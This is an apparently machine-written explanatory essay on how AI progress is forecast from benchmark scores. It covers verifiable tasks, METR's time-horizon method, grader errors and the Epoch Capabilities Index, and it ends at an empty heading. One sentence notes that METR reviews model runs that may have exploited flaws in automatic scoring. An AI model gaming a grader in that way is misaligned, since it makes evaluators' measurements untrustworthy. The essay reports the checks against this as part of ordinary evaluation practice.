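# Measurability and AI forecasting: what can be learned from tasks that can be scored, and about tasks that cannot

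## What counts as trend data, and what makes a task verifiable?

Quantitative AI forecasting uses measurements of past AI models to estimate what later models will be able to do and when. Some forecasters measure inputs, such as computing power and training data, while others record which tasks models complete. Both groups usually draw a line through the past measurements and extend it. Completed tasks are the more direct evidence, but no such record exists for a good deal of work. For example, Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, says the full automation of AI research has been so hard to measure that forecasters have relied on proxies, such as computing power and the length of the tasks that models can finish.

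A company might ask an AI model to repair a program that fails its tests, or to choose what the company's research team should work on next year.

Plotting progress on the repair job takes some work at the start and little afterwards. Someone collects a few hundred broken programs, gives them to each important model, runs the tests, and records the share that pass beside the model's release date. When a new model appears, the same scripts can be used to add another point. For the research job, someone first has to define a good research direction and find people competent to judge one. If the judges' opinions are not enough, the assessment must wait until the team has done the research, and even then nobody learns how the rejected directions would have turned out. Adding a second point means repeating all of this for a newer model, with judges who apply the same standard even though the field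 has changed.

### From scores to forecasts

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks, with a stated scoring rule, that researchers use to test many AI models. A grader, which can be a test program, a person or another model, decides whether each attempt succeeded. A score summarizes the grader's decisions, often as the percentage of tasks completed. Trend data are scores on a common scale for models released at different dates, and extrapolation extends the pattern in those scores to future dates.

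Keeping a common scale takes effort. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, replaced its set of tasks with a better one and accepted a slight change in the quantity it was estimating. Extrapolation also needs some scores above zero, because a series of zeros has no trend to extend. Epoch AI has argued that extrapolation is often the more reliable method for tasks that models already do with some minimal competence, but a poor one for tasks they cannot do at all.

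The best-known trend data in AI track the time horizon of models. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, at which the model succeeds with a stated probability, usually 50%. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) estimated the time horizon for models released between 2019 and 2025 and found that it had doubled about every seven months.

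### Level and rate

That result contains two separate pieces of information. The level is how good models are now, and the rate is how fast they improve. Write *h* for the best models' present time horizon, *H* for the horizon a forecaster is waiting for, and *D* for the doubling time, the calendar time in which the horizon doubles. If *D* stays constant, the wait is

*D* × log₂(*H* / *h*).

The forecast time to reach a target horizon is proportional to the doubling time but depends only logarithmically on the current horizon. Kwa and colleagues work through an example with OpenAI's o1, a 2024 model with a horizon of 39 minutes, and a doubling time of 218 days. A month of work is 167 hours, roughly 256 times as long as 39 minutes, so reaching it would take eight doublings, or 4.8 years. If o1's true horizon was only half as long, it would take one more doubling, which adds 0.6 years. If the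 doubling time was twice as long, the forecast would increase by 4.8 years. Overstating the current horizon tenfold would make the forecast only about two years too early.

The imbalance shrinks as the target gets closer. With two doublings to go, halving the level adds one doubling time to the wait, and halving the rate adds two. This matters more now than in 2025. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* marks measurements above 16 hours as unreliable with its current tasks, and a month of work is little more than three doublings above 16 hours.

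Levels are also harder to estimate than the rate of growth. METR (2026) estimates a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, a model from late 2025, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to over 20 hours. The rate is more certain because all the models attempt the same tasks. If the set contains too many easy tasks, every model's horizon comes out too long, but the slope of the trend line hardly changes.

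AI time horizons can differ between kinds of work in level, in growth rate or in both. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) found that horizons for operating a computer through its screen were 40 to 100 times shorter than for software and reasoning tasks but grew at a similar rate, which put computer use about two years behind. Tesla's self-driving software improved more slowly, with its horizon doubling about every 20 months. METR did not know which of these patterns describes the gap between benchmarks and real work. If only the level is lower for real work, a forecaster can keep the trend line and add a delay, but if the rate is slower, the gap widens every year and a fixed delay is not enough.

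### The parts of verifiability

A task is verifiable if people can check its success quickly, cheaply and with little disagreement. Some tasks may meet only some of these conditions, so it helps to consider each one separately.

Does a correct answer exist? An addition has one. A business strategy has better and worse versions and no correct one.

How much experts agree on a score depends on the experts as well as on the task. Kwa and colleagues had people grade AI-written changes to one of METR's own code repositories on a four-step scale from "needs a fundamental refactor" to "ready to merge". Scores from different maintainers of the code correlated at 88–91%, but scores from outside contractors correlated at only 50–60%.

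Jason Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law* lists some tasks that are much easier to check than to do, and others that are harder to check. A sudoku is an example of the first kind. An essay is an example of the second, because checking every statement in it may take longer than writing it. Checking time also depends on the grader. METR's maintainers took 3.5 minutes per attempt on average, and the contractors took eight.

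Verifiability depends partly on how soon the check can happen. Wei's example is a new diet, which anyone can propose in a sentence but which takes years to test. Delay is separate from cost because a larger budget would not make the diet's long-term effects appear any sooner.

Verifiability depends partly on how often the check errs, either by accepting bad work or by rejecting good work. Wei suggests that any layperson can quickly verify whether a website like Instagram works, but a layperson would see that the pages load and miss a security hole. Small error rates matter once models are good. If 2% of a benchmark's tasks are broken, no model can score above 98%, and METR points out that every model's time horizon at 99% reliability would then be zero.

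Wei's own list overlaps with these questions and adds two conditions that matter for training: a checker can handle many attempts at once and can rank them instead of only passing or failing them. Developers use such checks in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a training method that rewards a model when an automatic check accepts its output.

People can also make a task more verifiable. An answer key makes a competition problem trivial to check, and a thorough set of tests lets people check code without reading it. Someone has to write the key or the tests, but they can then be reused for every model in a benchmark, whereas a human reviewer has to be paid for each attempt.

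Here is roughly how five tasks fare. Apart from the code change, for which there are measurements, the entries are estimates.

| Task | Correct answer? | Expert agreement | Cost of a check | Delay | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formal proof, written so that a computer can check each step | Yes | Near total, once the statement is fixed | Computer time | Usually short | Very rare, though the formal statement may not match the intended theorem |
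| Code change | Partly: it must work, but many designs will do | High among maintainers, lower among outsiders | Almost nothing for tests, minutes for a reviewer | Minutes; upkeep problems show months later | Tests miss what they do not cover |
| Legal memo | For citations, yes; for the advice, often no | Moderate | Hours of a lawyer's time | Days; a court may rule years later or never | Reviewers overlook things, and sound advice can lose in court |
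| Business strategy | No | Low | A panel's time, or the cost of carrying it out | Years | Luck and competitors blur the result |
| Research agenda | No | Low | A panel's time, or years of research | Years, sometimes decades | Nobody sees what the rejected agenda would have produced |

Tasks in the same row can be easy to check in some respects and hard in others. A business strategy eventually produces profits or losses, which are easy to count but hard to attribute to the strategy. A clerk could verify the citations in a legal memo in an hour, but two good lawyers will disagree about its advice. A benchmark builder who needs an automatic grader will tend to include the citations and leave out the advice.

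### Well-specified, short, easy and messy

Verifiability is easy to confuse with properties that often accompany it, such as being well specified. A task is well specified if its instructions make clear what counts as success. "Find a diet that lowers the rate of heart disease over twenty years" is well specified but very slow to check. Some other tasks are scored automatically by a rule that the instructions do not fully disclose, so the model has to guess how the grader weighs speed against accuracy.

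Verifiable tasks can be long or difficult. The automatically scored tasks that Kwa and colleagues used take humans from about a second to many hours. Wei mentions the hard problem of finding the smallest hexagon that holds eleven unit hexagons. A program can immediately confirm that a proposed packing fits and is smaller than the previous record, though not that it is the smallest possible.

A messy task has unclear goals, missing context, irreversible steps or slow feedback, or involves other people. Kwa and colleagues scored messiness by counting how many of 16 factors a task has, including a changing environment, real-time coordination and no way to check one's answer along the way. Their longer tasks averaged 3.2 out of 16, and none scored above 8. They estimated that "write a good research paper" would score between 9 and 15. Only some of the factors concern checking. In chess, for example,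 an opponent can exploit mistakes and moves can't be taken back, but the result is clear. Messy work and unverifiable work therefore overlap but are not the same, and a benchmark could in principle become much messier while keeping its automatic grader.

Construct validity is the degree to which a score reflects the ability that a benchmark is meant to measure. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of 445 articles on language-model benchmarks, warns that when construct validity is low, a high score may be irrelevant or even misleading. Scoring the task reliably does not fix this. The construct validity of GDPval, OpenAI's benchmark of realistic tasks from many occupations, is disputed. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) notes that models matched industry experts on GDPval soon after its release while AI's effects on the economy stayed muted, and concludes that the benchmark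 does not capture messy real jobs. That is plausible, but slow adoption by companies would produce the same pattern.

### Two claims about what forecasters can measure

People who worry about this may make the strong claim that only verifiable tasks yield trend data, or the weaker claim that verifiable tasks yield it far more cheaply and reliably than other tasks.

Wei comes close to the strong claim by observing that virtually all popular benchmarks of the past ten years had agreed answers and fast, scalable, low-noise checks, and that benchmarks without these "would struggle to become popular". Popularity matters because a trend needs somebody to keep running the test for years. But a determined owner could do that for an unpopular benchmark too, so the observation fits the weaker claim better.

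One Epoch AI writer ran into this constraint when trying to predict when AI could take over parts of the job. The writer could apply METR's trend to a software task that would take a person several days, but had no clear trend to extend for writing a newsletter article, which the writer finds much easier. The forecast for the article (even odds by late 2028 or early 2029) was based on intuition. The proposed remedy was to pick real work tasks, judge the AI's attempts subjectively, and repeat this regularly. If someone did that for several years with a steady standard, the results would be trend data on a task that has no easy test, and the strong claim would be false. Part of this already exists. Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (2026) describes most benchmarks as narrowly scoped but mentions the Remote Labor Index, in which people grade AI work on real freelance projects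 against work by humans.

Human grading takes many hours but is feasible, at least for small pieces of work. Kwa and colleagues ran 12 leading models on 170 tasks about eight times each, or about 16,000 attempts. Grading them all by hand would take around 950 hours at the maintainers' rate of 3.5 minutes per attempt, and nearly 2,200 at the contractors' rate of eight minutes. By comparison, the project already drew on 2,529 hours of human attempts at the tasks. Each further model would add 80 to 180 hours of grading, or more if the work were longer, because harder pieces take longer to review.

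Reliability is the more difficult half of the weaker claim. Contractors who grade the same code changes differently in the same month are unlikely to keep to one standard for five years. Averaging over many attempts reduces the effect of random disagreement, but it doesn't correct for a drift in the standard. If reviewers grow stricter as models improve, scores can stay flat while the work gets better, and a forecaster would conclude that progress had stopped.

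## Why does a trend need a fixed success criterion?

A forecaster who plots two models on one chart assumes that the difference in their scores reflects a difference between the models. This is true only if both models attempted the same tasks and were graded by the same standard. If the tasks or the standard change, someone has to redo the earlier measurements or convert them to make them comparable.

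### The cost of changing the standard

Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's results for 26 AI models on 228 tasks. Programs had scored the attempts, so grading them cost very little. Suppose instead that experts had to grade every attempt by hand, that each model tried each task six times, and that one attempt took half an hour to grade. Half an hour is far more than METR's maintainers needed for a small code change, but it is not much for a legal memo or a research plan. The total would be

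228 × 26 × 6 = 35,568 attempts, or 17,784 hours of grading.

That is nearly nine years of full-time work for one expert. A 27th model would add 1,368 attempts and 684 hours, which a well-funded group could manage. But if the experts decided after the 27th model that their standard had been too lenient, they would also have to regrade all the earlier attempts.

METR avoids most of this expense. For a new model, it launches six runs per task, scores them automatically, and has people review only the runs that may have exploited a flaw in the scoring. Even so, an evaluation typically takes at least one to two weeks.

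A group that saves every model's output can rescore it by a new standard without rerunning the old models. Saved output doesn't help when the tasks change, because the old models never attempted the new tasks.

### When the tasks change

Tasks have to change because benchmarks saturate: the best models score so high that the benchmark no longer separates them. Greg Burnham, who leads benchmarking at Epoch AI, estimates that GPQA, a set of difficult science questions from late 2023, took about two years to saturate, and counts that as a success. A ten-year trend therefore has to cover several sets of tasks. METR's set is also running out of tasks that the newest models fail.

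METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports the effects of one such change. METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and updated 53, then re-estimated time horizons for the same models. The estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while the estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. These shifts made the trend line steeper, and the doubling time since 2023 went from 165 days to 131. Eight doublings take 3.6 years at the first rate and 2.9 years at the second. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different distribution of difficulty.

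METR re-estimated only 14 of the 33 models for this comparison. Some of the others were no longer publicly available, some had been too far behind the best models to affect the trend, and some, such as GPT-2 and GPT-3, would have needed major changes to the software that lets a model use tools. To extend the line back to 2019, METR combined the new estimates with the old ones for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. The combined line has the same doubling time as the original, 196 days. This is somewhat reassuring, but the lines agree partly because both start from the same three estimates.

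The software around the model is part of the test too. METR ran five models on the old tasks in both its old and its new evaluation software. GPT-4o's time horizon was 9.2 minutes in the old software and 6 minutes in the new, while Claude Sonnet 4.5's rose from 122 minutes to 164. Much of the variation is noise, but two of the five models did significantly better in the old software.

### When the grader makes mistakes

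Even if the tasks stay the same, the grader can distort a trend. Let *p* be the share of attempts that truly succeed. The grader wrongly accepts a share *a* of the failures and wrongly rejects a share *b* of the successes. The observed success rate is then

*p*(1 − *b*) + (1 − *p*)*a* = *a* + *p*(1 − *a* − *b*).

The first term on the left is good work that the grader accepts, and the second is bad work that it accepts. In *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) apply this relation to language models that grade other models' answers. They point out that grading errors tend to raise the scores of weak models and lower those of strong ones, because a weak model produces more bad work that can be wrongly accepted, while a strong model produces more good work that can be wrongly rejected. The observed rate is too high when *p* is below *a*/(*a* +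 *b*) and too low when *p* is above it.

A trend depends on the difference between two models' success rates. If *a* and *b* stay constant, the standalone *a* term cancels when one observed rate is subtracted from the other, so the observed gain is the true gain multiplied by 1 − *a* − *b*. Suppose the true success rate rises from 0.2 to 0.4 in a year, while the grader wrongly accepts 10% of failures (*a* = 0.1) and wrongly rejects 20% of successes (*b* = 0.2). The observed rate rises from 0.24 to 0.38, so a gain of 20 percentage points looks like 14.

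If the grader becomes stricter in the second year, wrongly accepting only 5% of failures but wrongly rejecting 40% of successes, the observed rate is 0.27 and most of the gain disappears.

| | True rate | *a* | *b* | Observed rate | Corrected with first-year errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.24 | 0.20 |
| Second year, same grader | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.38 | 0.40 |
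| Second year, stricter grader | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.27 | 0.24 |

The last column uses a correction that Lee and colleagues take from earlier statistical work. Solving the equation for *p* gives

*p* = (observed rate − *a*) / (1 − *a* − *b*).

The correction recovers the true value when it uses the right error rates. If it applies last year's error rates to scores from this year's stricter grader, it gives 0.24, and a forecaster would see four points of progress instead of the actual 20.

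A forecaster can therefore measure a trend using a stable grader with known errors, even if the errors are large. If the errors are stable but unknown, the forecaster can still rank the models correctly but may misjudge how well they perform. The grader in the example would never pass more than 80% of attempts, and someone who did not know this could mistake 80% for a limit of AI. A drifting grader cannot be used to measure a trend unless someone remeasures its errors each time.

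FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard math problems with answers that a program can check, is a real example of large errors that forecasters can correct. In June 2026, Epoch AI corrected 135 of the problems and removed another 12, together 42% of the set, according to its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*. Some older models have scores only on the flawed version. Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* gives an error rate of 43% for the main part of that version, so a perfect model could have scored only 57%. Epoch AI rescales the old scores so that 57% counts as 100%, which turns a score of 40% into 70%. This is the correction above with *a* = 0 and *b* = 0.43. It works if the flawed problems were about as hard as the others and no model gave the same wrong answer as the key.

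### Measuring the grader's errors

To find *a* and *b*, people grade a sample of the attempts that the automatic grader has already marked. Lee and colleagues calculate that if the grader wrongly accepts 30% of failures and wrongly rejects 10% of successes, about 200 hand-graded attempts can be enough to estimate the true success rate to within five percentage points. At half an hour each, grading them takes 100 hours of expert time, compared with 684 hours to grade all of a model's attempts by hand.

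This makes an automatic grader practical for work that only experts can judge, but the human verdicts have to be right. Lee and colleagues treat them as the truth and assume that people either agree or have a rule for settling disagreements. If the experts become stricter over the years, the corrected trend will reflect that change too. Experts often disagree about research proposals, so it may be unclear which verdict to calibrate against.

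One sample may not be enough for all the models either. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, studied what happens when evaluators measure a grader's errors once and use them to correct the scores of several models. This takes less work than measuring them for each model, but it fails if the grader makes different errors on different models' answers. Any mismatch gets divided by 1 − *a* − *b*, so a poor grader magnifies it. In Fiedler's test on a benchmark with known answers, one grader's value of 1 − *a* − *b* on biology questions was 0.38 for one model's answers and only 0.09 for another's, barely better than guessing. In one biology comparison, sharing the error rates made the better model appear worse with high confidence. Fiedler recommends checking the grader separately on each model before sharing error rates between them. A trend line also compares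 models, so whoever maintains it would need new human verdicts for every important release.

Even an unchanged grader can become less accurate as models improve. A simple grader can reject a right answer because of its form. Stanford AI Lab gives the example of a grader that accepts "4" but not "$4.00". Better models attempt harder problems, whose answers can take many more forms. *Benchmarks Saturate When the Model Gets Smarter Than the Judge* (Ballon, Algaba and colleagues, 2026) had five leading models solve 4,181 olympiad-level mathematics problems. Two language models, the benchmark's original grader Omni-Judge and the newer GPT-5 mini, then compared the solutions with the answer key.

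The choice of grader changed which model came first. On the hardest problems, Omni-Judge scored one model 12 points lower than GPT-5 mini did and another model four points higher. Two mathematicians examined 100 of the cases where the graders disagreed about GPT-5's answers. Excluding errors in the benchmark itself, Omni-Judge was wrong in 96.4% of these cases, usually because it misjudged whether two expressions were equal. All five models were fairly recent, so the experiment does not measure drift over time. But if a grader makes more errors on hard problems and misgrades some models more than others, its errors will probably change as new models arrive, even if the grader stays the same.

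### Joining benchmarks on one scale

Old scores can still be useful after a benchmark has saturated or a model has been withdrawn. Educational testers developed item-response models to compare students who sat different exams. These statistical models estimate the ability of the test-takers and the difficulty of the questions together. Epoch AI uses one to combine many benchmarks into a single measure, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI).

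Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula. Each AI model has a capability *C*, and each benchmark has a difficulty *D* and a slope *α*. The expected score is

1 / (1 + e^(−*α*(*C* − *D*))).

A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The slope determines how quickly scores rise around that point. WeirdML and ARC-AGI, two benchmarks in the index, have the same difficulty, 145.4, but ARC-AGI has a much steeper slope, so a model needs to gain about 13 points of capability to go from 20% to 80% on ARC-AGI, compared with about 35 on WeirdML.

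Benchmarks can be placed on a common scale when some models have been tested on more than one of them. For example, an easy benchmark and a hard one might both have a slope of 0.1. If an old model scored 50% on the easy benchmark and 12% on the hard one, the formula would put the hard benchmark 20 points higher in difficulty. A new model that was tested only on the hard benchmark and scored 73% would be ten points above that benchmark's difficulty, and therefore 30 points above the old model. It would probably score about 95% on the easy benchmark. If no model had been tested on both, the scores could not be used to compare the two benchmarks' difficulty.

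Epoch AI estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) describes the original version, which used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. The current index covers 264 models and 59 benchmarks. It includes a model only if at least four of its scores lie between 10% and 90%, because scores near 0% or 100% give little information about a model's capability. Ho and colleagues think their method probably overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks for the same reason, since few models have done well on them yet.

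The method also assumes that one number can describe a model. This works fairly well because models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others. But Ho and colleagues found that several Claude models did better than predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that involves images. Adding many coding benchmarks would therefore raise the scores of some companies' models more than others.

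### What an ECI point means

Benchmark scores do not determine the zero or the unit of the scale. Adding ten to every capability and every difficulty leaves all the predicted scores unchanged, and so does doubling them all while halving the slopes. Epoch AI therefore has to choose two fixed points, and it sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet (2024) at 130 and GPT-5 (2025) at 150. In the original version, which used different reference points, GPT-5 had a capability of 2.65. A model's value can also change slightly when Epoch AI adds other models' results and fits everything again.

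The spacing between models also depends on which curve the formula uses. With a slope of 0.1, going from 50% to 73% on a benchmark takes ten points, and so does going from 73% to 88%. The two improvements count as equal because the formula uses a logistic curve. Another S-shaped curve could keep the models in the same order but space them differently. Epoch AI's *FAQ* calls the scale linear and says a ten-point jump should in theory be equally impressive anywhere on it. That is a reasonable convention, but the benchmark scores alone cannot establish it.

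This affects how much a forecaster can rely on a trend in the index. Epoch AI reports that the best models have gained 14 points a year since September 2024, when the first reasoning models (which work through a problem at length before answering) appeared, compared with six points a year for non-reasoning models. Changing the index's zero and unit would not change the ratio of 14 to six, but using a different curve could.

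Some forecasters prefer a scale whose units mean something outside the benchmarks. Nguyen and Fithian write that METR ties a model's ability to human working time, which is easy to interpret, while the ECI has no such tie and can therefore combine many more benchmarks. The two scales roughly agree. When Epoch AI launched the ECI, five points corresponded to about one doubling of METR's time horizon. At that rate, 14 points a year would be a doubling every 130 days, almost exactly METR's figure of 131 days since 2023. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because METR's time horizons are one of the inputs to the ECI and many of the other inputs are also coding and mathematics benchmarks.

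Only scored benchmarks can enter the ECI, since the formula needs a result between 0 and 100%. Humans can do the grading, as they do for the Remote Labor Index, which the ECI includes. But work that nobody has turned into a scored benchmark has no influence on the index, and Ho and colleagues say that their selection of benchmarks probably leans towards mathematics and reasoning. Combining benchmarks gives a longer trend than any single benchmark could, but the trend still doesn't cover the kinds of work that all of them leave out.

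### Ratings from side-by-side comparisons

Epoch AI leaves out benchmarks that rank models by preference, such as WebDev Arena, where people compare websites that two models have built. Preference ratings are attractive for work with no correct answer, because nobody has to define a good website or a good essay. People see two attempts and pick the one they like better. An Elo rating, a method borrowed from chess, then turns the results into numbers. If two models have ratings *R*₁ and *R*₂, the first should win with probability

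1 / (1 + 10^((*R*₂ − *R*₁)/400)).

A lead of 100 points means winning about 64% of the time.

The formula uses only the difference between the ratings, so it ranks the models without measuring them against a fixed standard. Suppose two models write legal memos that no lawyer would use, and lawyers prefer the first model's memo 64% of the time. The first model gets a rating 100 points higher. Two models that both write excellent memos could have the same gap. If every model improved by the same amount, all the ratings could stay the same. The ECI formula also uses only a difference, but it is the difference between a model's capability and the difficulty of a benchmark, whose tasks people can inspect. A capability of 145.4 means solving about half of ARC-AGI, while a rating of 1,400 only shows how a model compares with other models.

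Preference ratings can still show progress if old models, or their saved answers, stay in the comparison. A forecaster might then find, for example, that each year's best model beats the previous year's 70% of the time. Comparisons have an advantage over pass-or-fail grading, because a judge who becomes stricter is stricter with both answers. But judges' preferences can change, for example towards shorter answers, and the forecaster could not tell from the ratings when a model's memos will be good enough to send to a client.

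Comparing models' work with human work provides the missing fixed criterion. If judges compare each model's memo with one that a competent lawyer wrote for the same case, the model's score is the percentage of comparisons it wins, and 50% means that judges like the two equally. The lawyers' memos have to stay the same from year to year, and someone still has to check the judges, because the formula for grading errors also applies to win rates.

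## How does METR's time horizon turn scored tasks into a trend?

METR also uses human work as a fixed criterion. It times people on each task and has a program decide whether a model succeeded, without comparing the model's output with a person's. It then looks for the task length, measured by how long people take, at which the model succeeds half the time.

### Choosing and timing the tasks

Kwa and colleagues put together 170 tasks for the first version. The largest group is 97 software tasks from a collection called HCAST, which take people between one minute and 30 hours. Another seven are machine learning research problems that take eight hours each. Models from before 2023 could do hardly any of these, so METR wrote 66 tasks that take a person between one and 30 seconds. In a three-second task, the model picks the shell script out of four files. In a 56-minute task, it works out from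 examples how to convert data from one format to another, then writes a program to do it. In an eight-hour task, it has to speed up a tool for testing trading strategies 30-fold.

METR then paid skilled people to do most of the tasks while being timed. They had an average of about five years of experience in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity. METR calls each timed attempt a baseline, and takes the geometric mean of the successful ones as the length of the task. If one person needs one hour and another needs four, the task is two hours long, whereas an ordinary average would give two and a half. Thomas Kwa, the paper's first author, estimated in a January 2026 note for METR that ordinary averages would make times about 25% longer overall. The researchers had no baselines for 21 tasks, so they estimated those lengths themselves.

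Some tasks produce a number, such as how fast an improved program runs, instead of a pass or a fail. METR sets a pass mark for these tasks based on human performance. For the eight-hour research problems, the mark is the average score of people who worked on them for seven to nine hours.

### From success rates to a time horizon

Models usually fail more often on longer tasks. For each model, METR fits a logistic curve that predicts the chance of success from the length of the task. If *h* is the model's time horizon, *t* is the length of the task and *β* is the slope of the curve, the predicted chance is

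1 / (1 + e^(−*β*(log₂ *h* − log₂ *t*))).

The formula has the same form as the one behind the ECI, except that METR gets the difficulty of a task by timing people.

Suppose a model has a horizon of four hours and a slope of 0.6. On a four-hour task, the exponent is zero and the chance of success is 50%. A one-hour task is two doublings shorter, so the exponent is −1.2 and the chance is 77%. A 16-hour task is two doublings longer, and the chance is 23%.

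The same curve gives the horizon for any other success rate. An 80% chance means odds of four to one, so the task has to be ln(4) / 0.6 = 2.3 doublings shorter than four hours, or about 48 minutes. In Kwa and colleagues' data, the 80% horizons were similarly four to six times shorter than the 50% horizons.

The 80% horizon comes from the same fitted curve as the 50% horizon, and that curve has only two adjustable numbers. If a newer model does better on the longest tasks and no better on the short ones, the best-fitting curve may be flatter, and the 80% horizon can fall even though the model is no worse at anything. For example, a 50% horizon of six hours and a slope of 0.4 give an 80% horizon of 33 minutes, shorter than the older model's 48. Kwa warns about this in a METR note and calls the 80% horizon "kind of an afterthought".

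A four-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long the model works. METR finds that models are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The 50% success rate at the horizon is also an average across tasks, and a model's chance of success on a particular task can be much higher or lower. GPT-5 had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian found the same pattern across the whole data set. If repeated attempts at a task were independent, about 60% of the model-task pairs should have had all successes or all failures, but 83% did.

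The horizon also reflects how long tasks take a person who is new to the project, such as a freelancer, because METR's contractors had no background on the tasks. An employee who already knows the code might need much less time. Nor can a company necessarily hand over every task shorter than the horizon. Some work is worth automating only if the AI succeeds at least 98% of the time. Kwa's METR note estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 very different tasks in each range of lengths, which is more than METR has in its whole set.

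### From time horizons to a doubling time

The last step is to plot the logarithm of each leading model's horizon against the model's release date and fit a straight line:

log₂ *h* = *a* + *b* × release date.

The doubling time is 1/*b*. The method uses release dates only at this step, so the earlier steps don't force the points onto a straight line. Nguyen and Fithian criticize other parts of the method but do not dispute the exponential growth, which they call entirely empirical.

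The horizon grew from two seconds for GPT-2, from 2019, to 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3, from 2025, or nearly 12 doublings in about six years. Kwa and colleagues fitted a line through all the leading models and found a doubling time of 207 days (95% confidence interval 166 to 240). They calculated the interval by repeatedly drawing random samples of the tasks and attempts and refitting the line. The 80% horizons doubled every 204 days, so the choice of success rate hardly affected the trend.

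Estimates that concentrate on newer models have all been faster:

| Tasks | Models | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Original 170 | 2019 to early 2025 | 207 days |
| Original 170 | 2024 only | 143 days |
| Revised 228 (January 2026) | Since 2023 | 131 days |
| Longer tasks added (November 2026) | Recent leading models | 3.6 months, or about 110 days |

The last row comes from METR's update of 20 November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Its full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". The update also includes a few tasks that test judgement, which METR's staff scored. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information for the figures, reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week.

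The forum post *METR Time Horizons* points out that METR's early suggestion that growth had sped up since 2024 rested on only six data points. After the January revision, the post put growth at ten times a year, up from about three, and predicted that it would probably slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning made up a large share of spending on computing power. A doubling every 3.6 months is still ten times a year, so METR's measurements did not show the slowdown by November 2026.

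The faster rate changes forecasts a lot. In 2025, Kwa and colleagues extended their trend line and projected that the time horizon would reach one month of work between mid-2028 and mid-2031. If the best models are now at 40 hours, a one-month horizon is about two doublings away. That would take seven months at the new rate and 14 at the old one, and both dates are before mid-2028.

All of these forecasts assume that the time horizon keeps doubling at a constant rate. METR compared several curves on the models released up to March 2025, and an exponential fitted far better than linear growth or a curve that reaches infinity at a finite date. An S-shaped curve, which would eventually level off, looks exponential at the start, so the data cannot show where it would flatten. One argument for faster growth is that an AI that could do any task a human can would have an infinite horizon, so the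 doublings should get quicker at some point. According to Kwa's METR note, the AI Futures Project's forecasting model has one number that sets how much easier or harder each successive doubling is, and changing it could move the arrival of AI that automates coding anywhere from 2028 to 2050. As of January 2026, there was little data to estimate that number.

### What happens if the task lengths are wrong

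Getting every task length wrong by the same factor changes the level of the horizons but not their doubling time, as a surplus of easy tasks does. If METR's contractors are so slow that every task is really half as long as METR thinks, all the horizons are twice as long as they should be.

Errors of this kind are probably large. On a few repairs to METR's own code, Kwa and colleagues found that contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintain the code. The models' success rates matched what the contractors' times would predict. For tasks like these, a four-hour horizon in contractor time could be 13 to 48 minutes in maintainer time. A forecaster who wants to know when AI could replace the maintainers has to allow for two to four more doublings of the horizon.

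An error that grows with task length does change the doubling time, by an amount that depends on the period. METR's longest tasks are about 10,000 times as long as its shortest, a range of 13.3 doublings. If the shortest lengths are right and the error grows steadily until the longest are twice what they should be, the true range is 12.3 doublings. The models took the same number of years to cover this smaller range, so the doubling time is 8% longer. This is why Kwa thinks errors in the baselines hardly matter for the long-run trend.

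Over a short period, the same error matters much more. Say the measured horizon rises from one hour to eight in a year. That is three doublings, or one every four months. If the eight-hour tasks really take four hours, there were only two doublings, or one every six months. In a METR note, Kwa credits this objection to a colleague, Tom Cunningham, who pointed out that most of the longer tasks have no baselines. If METR's guesses for those tasks are too high or too low, it could be misjudging how much progress sped up in 2025. The November 2026 figure is more exposed to this problem because, Faisal reports, most of the human times in the new set are estimates.

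METR treats each task's length as exactly known, even when it comes from one or two people or from a guess. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, by the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026), carried the uncertainty in the lengths through to the final results. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but the horizons were less stable. Their confidence intervals became 14% wider, and a systematic error in the lengths as large as the typical spread between people shifted the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

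METR's estimates of task length also ignore the time people spent on failed baseline attempts. In the first study, people made 558 attempts at the longer tasks and succeeded in 286. Someone giving up after five hours is some evidence that the task takes longer than five hours, so leaving out failures makes hard tasks look shorter than they are. When ErnestScribbler took failures into account, horizons rose by 28–47%. Kwa says METR leaves them out because people often failed for reasons that had little to do with the task. If so, the true correction would be smaller. Even the full correction is about half a doubling, which would shift a forecast by a few months.

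ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR gave harder tasks to stronger people, which would bias the trend. Stronger people would have finished the long tasks sooner than the people who did the easy tasks would have, so the long tasks would look too short compared with the short ones. The true doubling time would then be shorter than METR's estimate. METR could settle this by publishing which people did which tasks.

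### Is each doubling an equal step?

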